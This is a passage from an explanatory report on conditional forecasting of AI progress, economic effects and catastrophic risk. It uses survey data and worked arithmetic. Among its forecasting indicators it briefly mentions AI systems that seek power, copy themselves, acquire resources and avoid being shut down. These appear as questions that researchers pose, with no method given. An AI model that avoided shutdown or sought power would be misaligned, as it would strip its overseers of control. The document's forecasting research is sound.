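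In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. The two panels' growth forecasts within each scenario hardly differed. The gap in probabilities could be due to the different dates or the different people. If the dates explain the gap, a publisher could update the scenario probabilities more often than the longer, more expensive conditional forecasts.

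### Splitting the disagreement

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by dividing the variance of the pooled forecast into parts. They illustrated the method with two hypothetical forecasters of growth by 2030.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid (mean and standard deviation) | Growth otherwise (mean and standard deviation) |
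|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, 0.9 | 2.0%, 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, 0.9 | 2.4%, 0.6 |

On average they give rapid progress 25%. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure how unsure each forecaster is within a scenario. The variances are 0.9² = 0.81 for rapid progress and 0.6² = 0.36 otherwise. Weighted by the average probabilities of the scenarios, they come to 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.47.

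2. Measure how far the forecasters disagree within a scenario. A's forecast for rapid progress counts four times as much as B's, because A considers rapid progress four times as likely. The pooled mean is then 7.6%, and the variance of the two means around it is 0.64. In the other scenario the pooled mean is 2.24% and the variance is about 0.04. The weighted total is 0.19.

3. Measure how much growth varies because each forecaster is unsure which scenario will occur. The pooled means are 5.36 points apart, which is 28.7 when squared. For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability *p*, the variance from this source is *p*(1 − *p*) times 28.7. Averaging over A and B gives 4.74.

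4. Measure how much growth varies because the forecasters disagree about the scenario's probability. The variance of 40% and 10% around their average is 0.15² = 0.0225. Multiplied by 28.7, it is 0.65.

The total is 6.05. In this invented case, disagreement about the pace of AI (0.65) matters more than disagreement about its effects (0.19), as Cunningham would expect.

For real respondents, the researchers first had to calculate the last column, because they had asked for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and calculated the forecast those answers implied for slow and moderate progress combined. For example, someone with an unconditional mean of 2.6%, a 20% chance of rapid progress and a mean of 5% if it happens must expect (2.6% − 0.2 × 5%) / 0.8 = 2.0% otherwise.

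Sometimes no answer is possible. If that person expected 7% under rapid progress and had an unconditional standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between her forecasts for the different scenarios would alone create more variance than her unconditional forecast contains. The researchers dropped such cases, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and the date. Some of these people may have been consistent but had beliefs that the fitted curves couldn't describe.

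For economists' forecasts of annual growth from 2025 to 2030, the result was very different from the invented example.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

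Most of the variance comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecasts. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about what growth would be in a given scenario. For labor force participation in 2050 (the share of adults working or looking for work), disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the economists' variance, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for only 0.2%.

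Economists disagree widely about AI progress, even though the share is only 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The share is small because step 4 multiplies their disagreement by the squared distance between the scenarios, and economists expect growth to be similar in all of them. The published figures imply that the pooled means for rapid progress and for the other two scenarios combined are only about one percentage point apart. Even if some economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen, and the average probability of rapid progress had still been 14%, their disagreement could have accounted for only about 5% of the variance.

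The result therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote and how they grouped them. If the top scenario had been more extreme, and economists had expected growth under it to be ten times as far from growth under the others, the same spread of probabilities would have produced a hundred times as much variance. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the total. The cap is sensible for a summary, but it lowers the forecasts of people who expect AI to transform the economy. The growth period also ends almost a year before the date of the scenarios, which leaves less time for them to affect growth.

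Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also introduces an error. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, but the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's economic effects. The error is probably small. If the standard deviation of their probabilities for slow progress is about 30 percentage points, and growth is 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress, the resulting variance is (0.3 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.03, or about 1.5% of the total. Reclassifying that as disagreement about AI progress would still leave most of the disagreement attributed to economic effects.

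Karger and colleagues discuss another weakness: two people can both assume rapid progress but imagine different AI systems. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. They conclude from the written rationales that people who departed from the scenario text mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Because most departures were in the same direction, they expect the effect on their results to be limited.

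A simpler comparison that uses no fitted curves supports their finding. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance forecast only slightly more growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Cunningham's claim therefore seems wrong for this panel, but it could still be right about the public debate, where some people expect growth of 30% a year. No group's median forecast came close to that, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme views. Respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical figures that the survey displayed prominently.

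### Risk forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) applies the same scenarios to catastrophes. Between May 19 and June 10, LEAP panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers were as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
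|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress implies a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is 12.5 times as high. Yet rapid progress adds less than one percentage point to the risk by 2030, compared with eight points by 2100. Publishers should print both probabilities and let readers work out the ratio, because "five times the risk" could also describe a rise from 0.001% to 0.005%.

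The institute's summary gives no figure for moderate progress, which experts consider the most likely scenario, so readers can't calculate the overall risk. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the other two, a forecaster who gave these answers could put the overall risk by 2100 anywhere from 2% to 10%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The researchers calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. It was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Calculating each expert's share first is better than dividing one median by the other, because the ratio of two medians may not match any expert's answers.

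The forecasts about democracy are harder to interpret. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that four or more will be authoritarian. These figures don't show how large the effect of rapid progress is, because the first is a central estimate and the second is the chance of an unusually bad outcome. Experts may well give four or more authoritarian states a 15% or 20% chance without assuming rapid progress, and the reported figures would be the same. A publisher should report the same quantile, or the probability of the same event, in every scenario. It should also compare rapid progress with slow progress, because an unconditional forecast already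 gives some weight to rapid progress and so understates the contrast.

### Removing a hidden condition

Some published forecasts apply to only one scenario without looking as if they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI are an example: 2039, 2050 and 2065 (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) all assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 80%:

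P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, given that it arrives before 2100).

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year when the last column reaches 50%, which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly over those 15 years, the median falls around 2057, about seven years later than the published date. The unconditional 90% quantile isn't reached by 2100, because the total by then is only 80%.

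The year 2057 is approximate, partly because the probability may not rise evenly. In the published dates, it takes 11 years to rise the 25 percentage points before 2050 and 15 years to rise the next 25. If it keeps slowing, the halfway point would come a little earlier. The 80% is also a median, as the dates apparently are, and the product of medians doesn't necessarily equal the median of each person's own product. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 80%, 95% and 40%, and give 30%, 50% and 90% for its arrival by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The product of the medians is 40%, but the median of the panelists' own products (24%, 47.5% and 36%) is 36%.

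The result is also sensitive to the 80%, which many respondents probably chose as a round number. With 90%, the same interpolation gives 2053, and with 70% it gives 2063. The organizers have everyone's answers and could calculate the result for each panelist. Until they publish that, an estimate much more precise than "the late 2050s" isn't justified.

The same correction applies to the institute's forecasts of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035, assuming that one occurs. If that assumption means that one occurs by 2050, the unconditional chance by 2035 is about 31%.

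The AI Futures authors' dates have a different condition, that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Multiplication alone can't remove this one. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it certainly doesn't arrive by 2050, so that branch adds nothing to LEAP's numbers. But AI could still automate research by 2027 in a world where governments or companies slow it down. The full calculation needs a forecast for that world too:

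P(by 2027) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2027 given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2027 given a slowdown).

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if someone does, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. She can truthfully say that the milestone is likely by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, while believing that it probably won't happen by then.

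The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody happens to slow AI down or that nobody would do so however alarming it became. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automating AI research by 2027 is technically feasible, and that governments will see it coming and intervene 80% of the time if it is feasible, but intervene only 10% of the time if it isn't. Among the futures without an intervention, research is automated in 0.5 × 20% / (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90%) ≈ 18%. If governments were unable to intervene, the figure would be 50%. The AI Futures forecast is presumably meant in the second sense, since its purpose is to describe what the technology allows. A reader who applies it to futures in which governments happen to do nothing will use it wrongly.

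### Conditional forecasts and causes

The 18% and the 50% differ because the absence of a slowdown is evidence about the technology. Any comparison between scenarios has the same problem, because a conditional forecast also reflects whatever else is likely to be true if the scenario occurs, and some of that may have nothing to do with AI.

Trade is a good example, since economists in the survey mentioned both trade wars and chip shortages. Suppose a trade war has a 50% chance and would lower growth by one percentage point. It would also make chips scarce, so rapid AI progress would have a 4% chance with a trade war and a 24% chance without one. Rapid progress would add half a percentage point to growth in either case.

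| | No rapid progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trade war | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| No trade war | 3.0% | 3.5% |

If progress is rapid, there is an 86% chance that no trade war occurred, and expected growth is 3.36%. If progress isn't rapid, that chance is 44%, and expected growth is 2.44%. The growth gap between the scenarios is about 0.9 points, almost twice the 0.5 points that AI contributes. A minister who subsidized AI expecting 0.9 points of extra growth would be disappointed, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

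Karger and colleagues add this warning to their best-known estimate, that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. They started with a labor force participation rate of 62%, which economists expect to fall by 7 points to 55.0% with rapid progress and by 2.8 points to 59.2% with slow progress. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI, which is 60% of the fall with rapid progress. Among about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

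According to a footnote, worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in more than their AI, so the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect". The abstract omits this warning and describes the jobs as "attributable to AI". The figure also counts people who have left the labor force, some of whom might have retired early because their investments did well. Counting all of these people as "lost jobs" adds a claim that the forecasters didn't make.

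LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show even more clearly that people treat a scenario as evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. For 2026, the forecasts are $25 billion and $31 billion. AI's abilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026. Experts presumably reasoned that if AI becomes so capable by 2030, it must already be improving quickly and helping criminals. That is a sensible way to answer the question, but the $6 billion difference for 2026 reflects how the assumption changes their view of the present. Slowing AI down in 2029 couldn't prevent those losses.

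A publisher can avoid most of the confusion by writing "in futures with rapid progress, economists expect growth of 3.5%" rather than "rapid progress would raise growth to 3.5%". If readers need to know what an action would achieve, the organizer has to ask about it directly. Karger and colleagues did this for six policies, including a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. They told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the political conditions that might lead to its adoption. The median economist expected the basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points by 2030.

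If respondents had been asked only to forecast labor force participation under a basic income law, their answers would have been hard to use. Many of them thought that rapid AI progress would make such a law more likely. A future with a basic income is therefore more likely to be one in which AI has already taken many jobs, so respondents would expect low participation there even if they thought the payments didn't discourage anyone from working.

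## Finding the assumptions on which the forecast depends

An organizer could attach many assumptions to a forecast besides the pace of AI progress. A panel could also give forecasts for a world with a trade war, a chip shortage or a law that slows AI down, but most readers would not finish a report that included them all. To choose a few, the organizer can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the forecast substantially.

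### Scoring an indicator

Value of information measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer to a question. For example, a forecaster might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and give a 20% chance to an indicator, which is an earlier, observable event. If the indicator occurs, she will raise her forecast of a catastrophe to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. Her forecasts are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

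One measure of her uncertainty is the variance, which for a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). It is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when she is certain.

| | Chance | Her forecast | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows | | 10% | 0.090 |
| The indicator occurs | 20% | 30% | 0.210 |
| The indicator does not occur | 80% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Average once she knows | | 10% | 0.080 |

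On average, the indicator removes 0.010, or about 11%, of her uncertainty. If it occurs, she will be less certain than before, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The gain comes from the more likely case, in which the indicator does not occur and her forecast falls below 10%.

Researchers who study forecasts of AI risk usually use logarithms instead of variances. If *U* is the outcome, *C* is the indicator and H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), then

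value of information = H(P(*U*)) − P(*C*) × H(P(*U* given *C*)) − P(not *C*) × H(P(*U* given not *C*)).

Dividing this by H(P(*U*)) gives a percentage of the maximum, where 100% means the indicator fully determines the outcome. The indicator in the example scores about 14%.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on an online forum, gives a version of the formula that also accepts inconsistent answers. In its example, someone who starts at 10% thinks through one indicator and finds that her answers imply 13%. The post treats such a change of mind as a sign that the indicator is informative. These changes are a good reason to ask about indicators, but including them in the score distorts it. If a forecaster gives 10% overall and then 13% whether or not the indicator occurs, the indicator is irrelevant, but the formula still gives it 1.4%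 of the maximum score. An organizer should have forecasters settle on one overall figure before calculating any scores.

### Conditional trees

A score is useful only if someone has thought of good indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for getting indicators from experts. A conditional tree starts with the present probability of an outcome. At each indicator it splits into two branches, one where the indicator occurs and one where it doesn't, and each branch ends in a new probability. The researchers did this work for the Forecasting Research Institute from May 2022 to October 2023.

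1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which meant a world population below 5,000. They then described a path of increasingly strong warning signs, at first for 2030, 2050 and 2070, though the interviewers later let people choose their own years. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of occurring, if necessary assuming the earlier ones.

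2. A separate team turned the warning signs into 75 questions with resolution criteria, since few experts have practice at this.

3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose questions for a longer survey. They also included two questions at random from the bottom half of the rankings.

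4. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the interviews, estimating how likely the event was and what they would think about extinction if it happened. Eleven experts did the same for random subsets, so only four to six of them rated each question.

The experts surveyed put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. For some of the top questions, the table shows the average score, as a percentage of the maximum, and the average factor by which a "yes" answer would multiply the risk.

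| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response achieves little (2050) | 6.34%, ×23 | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people in a country from voting, moving freely or reaching their money (2030) | 3.55%, ×13 | 1.26%, ×1.9 |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.59%, ×2.4 | 3.00%, ×1.4 |
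| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37%, ×1.9 | 0.18%, ×0.8 |
| Spending on AI is high, and safety work lags behind (2070) | 0.54%, ×1.3 | 10.19%, ×4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37%, ×0.8 | 14.71%, ×1.5 |

An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals people intend. The experts considered the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 a bad sign, and this question by far their most informative. The superforecasters considered the absence mildly reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is because a world without aligned AGI in 2070 may have no AGI at all. Listing this indicator without saying how each group interpreted it would mislead some readers.

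The rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave the event in the 2030 question about voting and money a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer alone scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven people's scores must have averaged about 0.5%, and the question would rank well down the list on their answers alone. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half, about AI buying goods on its own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

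The wording of a scenario can affect whether it raises or lowers a forecast. A reader asked why the experts thought a "warning shot" would raise the risk of extinction, since a scare might make governments act. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a few experts had answered and that the event described, people losing access to voting or money, might not provoke a useful response. In another of the institute's studies, with many of the same people, the warning shots killed many people or did great damage. The participants who were concerned about AI risk said such events would lower their estimate, mostly because society would react.

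The researchers also compared their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025).

The interviews probably did produce better questions, but nine times better is a generous estimate. Without the one answer worth 25%, the ratio would fall to roughly six. Most of the interview questions had already done well in a quick round that included some of the same superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the questions from forecasting sites for their popularity. People on those sites also choose questions that interest them and have no reason to look for signs of extinction. The interview method also takes a lot of work, and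 McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### Cruxes between opposing groups

An indicator that would change one person's mind may not help explain why two people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used an adversarial collaboration to look for indicators that would explain why people disagree. In this method, people with opposing views show that they can state each other's case fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

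Eleven "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven "concerned" experts took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They debated online and summarized each other's views in video calls. Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours and concerned participants a median of 31. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

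The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into questions for 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, to 21.5 points. Skeptics would worry more if they saw a real demonstration, and concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one.

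Arithmetic helps explain why short-term questions do so little to narrow disagreement. Suppose a concerned expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance, a skeptic gives it 1%, and both give an indicator a 30% chance of occurring. Each person's possible new forecasts, weighted by probability, must average to their current one. So if the expert would stay more worried than the skeptic whether or not the indicator occurs, the expected gap between them stays at exactly 19 points, even if the outcome changes both forecasts a lot.

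The gap can shrink on average if they disagree about how likely the indicator is.

| | Chance of indicator | Catastrophe, if it occurs | Catastrophe, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Gap | | 20 points | 14.4 points |

If the indicator's real chance is 30%, halfway between their estimates, the average gap falls from 19 points to about 16. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI. If the 2023 participants also agreed about them, few questions for 2030 could have brought their forecasts much closer.

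The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years get a lot of public attention but were a weak crux for both groups. One question that scored very well was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about the risk, but it doesn't help readers, who would still need to know what might change the peers' minds.

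Longer-term questions were more informative. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. A publisher presenting both groups' views should print the dates 2045 and 2450 next to the risk forecasts, even though no one can check those dates soon.

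A crux for a forecast is not always a crux for a decision. One skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. If a minister agrees, an indicator that moves the forecast between 1% and 25% has a high value of information but doesn't change her decision.

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a pilot survey that found a stronger crux on a narrower question. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Using twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase.

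The median expert gave such a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that finding out whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement, but the published medians support this only for the case where it does. Nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts, perhaps because many of the experts already expected AI to reach this level. If so, the experts' forecasts would be the ones to fall if AI did not reach it. With so few forecasters, either METR's conclusion or this explanation could be wrong.

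The crux did not explain the disagreement about the consequences. Respondents also forecast four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The written reasons suggest that this was partly because respondents interpreted the assumption differently. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this.

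### Question clusters

Indicators can also show which of several scenarios the world is heading for. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed writing clusters of questions to give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began applying the idea on a public forecasting site called Foretell. The site's successor belongs to RAND, whose Forecasting Initiative describes the procedure in *Issue Decomposition* (2022).

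The organizer starts with a broad issue and lists the drivers that directly influence it, dividing them into sub-drivers if necessary. For each driver, the organizer chooses signals, which are specific events or measurements that forecasters can predict. Analysts then combine the forecasts into a dashboard, summary or index, a step the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls recomposition.

To connect a signal to scenarios, the organizer can ask how likely the signal would be in each one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to slow progress by 2030, 45% to moderate progress and 15% to rapid progress, and considers two signals for the end of 2027.

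| Signal | Chance if slow, moderate, rapid | Rapid progress, if the signal appears | Rapid progress, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at month-long research projects | 2%, 15%, 70% | 58% | 5% |
| AI companies' revenue doubles again | 60%, 70%, 80% | 18% | 9% |

The first figure, 58%, is 0.15 × 70% divided by the signal's total chance, which is 0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 15% + 0.15 × 70% = 18.05%. The first signal removes about 32% of the forecaster's uncertainty about rapid progress, measured by variance, and the second removes about 1%. Revenue would rise in almost any of these futures, though its rise would probably get more news coverage.

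Signals in a cluster can overlap. If an AI that can do a month's research also brings in more revenue, someone who updates on each signal separately counts some of the evidence twice. If an index simply averages the signals, an uninformative one can cancel out an important one. The organizer should ask forecasters directly about the most likely combinations of signals, or at least publish each signal next to the index.

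### Publishing the model

A forecaster can also publish the whole calculation and let readers change the assumptions. The AI Futures Project does this for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its model has three methods for estimating how much progress this milestone requires, based on the length of the software tasks AI can do, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it). Each forecaster assigns weights to the methods, and the model combines the results in a weighted mixture. On the project's website, readers can switch between the methods and try other inputs.

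The forecasters give uplift the most weight. The task lengths have a clear measurement but no clear finishing line, since nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before a company could do without its engineers. In August the group explained the uplift method with a simplified version that has three inputs. It assumes that the excess over normal speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate, so

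months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which ones affect the date most.

| Input changed | Months to go |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
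| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest after a correction | 15 |
| The required uplift is 32, as in the full model | 25 |

Of the three assumptions, the present uplift makes the largest difference to the forecast, and it is the only one that someone could measure today. A publisher with room for only one assumption should print that one. Printing it also lets readers who distrust surveys in which a company's staff rate its product substitute a lower number and see how the forecast changes, which a panel median does not allow.

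But readers can change only what the builders included in the model. Until this year it left out the time needed to train a new AI before a software improvement takes effect, and adding this slowed the progress it forecasts after the Automated Coder. The model still leaves out AI that improves chip design and production, and it treats data as no more of a bottleneck than algorithms. The forecasters use their judgment to correct for such gaps. Halstead's version of the model gave the milestone a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The group publishes the model's result next to the forecaster's own, so readers can see how far the builders trust the model.

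Kokotajlo was also somewhat reassured that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for all three and they share the rest of the model. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simplified version's results before choosing his inputs.

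A model that turns guesses into a date can make the guesses look like measurements. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A single figure would hide this range, which comes from not having looked at the die. CSET recommends reporting both the lower end, which it calls belief, and the upper end, which it calls plausibility. A publisher of the simplified model's forecast could similarly replace "May 2028" with "13 to 44 months, depending mainly on how much AI speeds up coding today".

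### Where these methods go wrong

A tree of yes-or-no indicators quickly becomes unwieldy, because four indicators have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four leading indicators, and seven people completed the exercise. By then, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates of the risk, which helped raise the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. The researchers couldn't tell whether events or the exercise itself had changed their minds. They eventually drew a simplified tree with only two indicators, which is about as many as a reader can follow. Even a small tree may suit some people badly. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that two questions can be nearly the same to someone who thinks everything depends on competent institutions and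 quite separate to someone else. It suggests having people fill in each other's trees instead of imposing one tree on everybody.

Another mistake is to turn the tree into a chain. Suppose an analyst argues that catastrophe requires AI to automate research (40%), progress then to accelerate (50%), and people then to lose control (20%). Multiplying these gives 4%, but that leaves out every catastrophe that happens some other way, such as a terrorist using an ordinary AI model to make a pathogen. If the chance of catastrophe is 3% in the 60% of futures where AI never automates research, that adds 1.8 points, nearly half as much again. Adding more steps to the chain makes the argument look more careful while pushing the total lower. A tree guards against this because someone has to estimate the risk on the "no" branches too. The superforecasters said that if none of their four warning signs appeared,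 they would cut their estimate by about 70%, to roughly 0.3%, whereas a chain through the same four events would have put it at zero.

Organizers are also tempted to choose indicators that are easy to measure. RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day, produces a clear score, but the forecasters in METR's pilot said they would learn little from AI beating people on it, because many already expected that by 2027. If a forecaster gives an indicator a 98% chance and a catastrophe 10%, seeing the indicator can't raise her catastrophe forecast above 10.2%. Even if the indicator's absence would rule out catastrophe, learning whether it occurs would remove only about 0.2% of the variance. In the comparison by McCaslin and colleagues, a question about AI-made movies had attracted more traders (1,023) than any other in the set but scored 0.00% of the maximum.

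The opposite problem, that stronger indicators take too long to resolve, is harder to fix. The experts' questions for 2050 and later scored 5.9% on average, compared with only 0.63% for their 2030 questions, one of the few statistically significant differences in the study. Their best question, about aligned AGI, depends partly on a survey of expert opinion and won't resolve until 2070. An organizer who wants indicators people can watch this decade has to accept weaker ones, and should include their scores so that readers don't expect too much of them.

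## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Readers of scenarios will want to know how likely each one is. Some publishers omit probabilities, as the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, did with its four scenarios for AI in 2030. Karger and colleagues included them, reporting that economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. A publisher can also give probabilities for particular events but not for the scenarios. Planners and forecasters have argued for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and climate scientists and central bankers have tried some of these approaches.

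### The planners' case

Herman Kahn, who popularized scenarios as a planning tool while at RAND in the 1950s, used them to think about nuclear war. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, describes scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. A good scenario shows how a situation could come about step by step, and what each side could do along the way to prevent it. Even a very unlikely scenario can do this. A planner could see, without knowing the exact chance of nuclear war, that Washington and Moscow should have a direct line to each other.

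The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. In 1972 his team had shown Shell's managers a future in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped, about a year before this happened. Wack complained that forecasts are often right, because next year usually resembles this one, but fail at major turns, when managers most need them. His successor, Peter Schwartz, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), because managers would then take only the most likely one seriously. He also warned against sets of three, since people treat the middle one as the forecast. LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are such a set, and the moderate one did get the highest average, though the panelists may really have expected that scenario.

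Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the planners' case a more formal basis in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), also from RAND. They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. Their method starts with a plan, which a computer runs through thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common. They consider likelihood only after that, when they ask how likely those futures would have to be before another plan became better.

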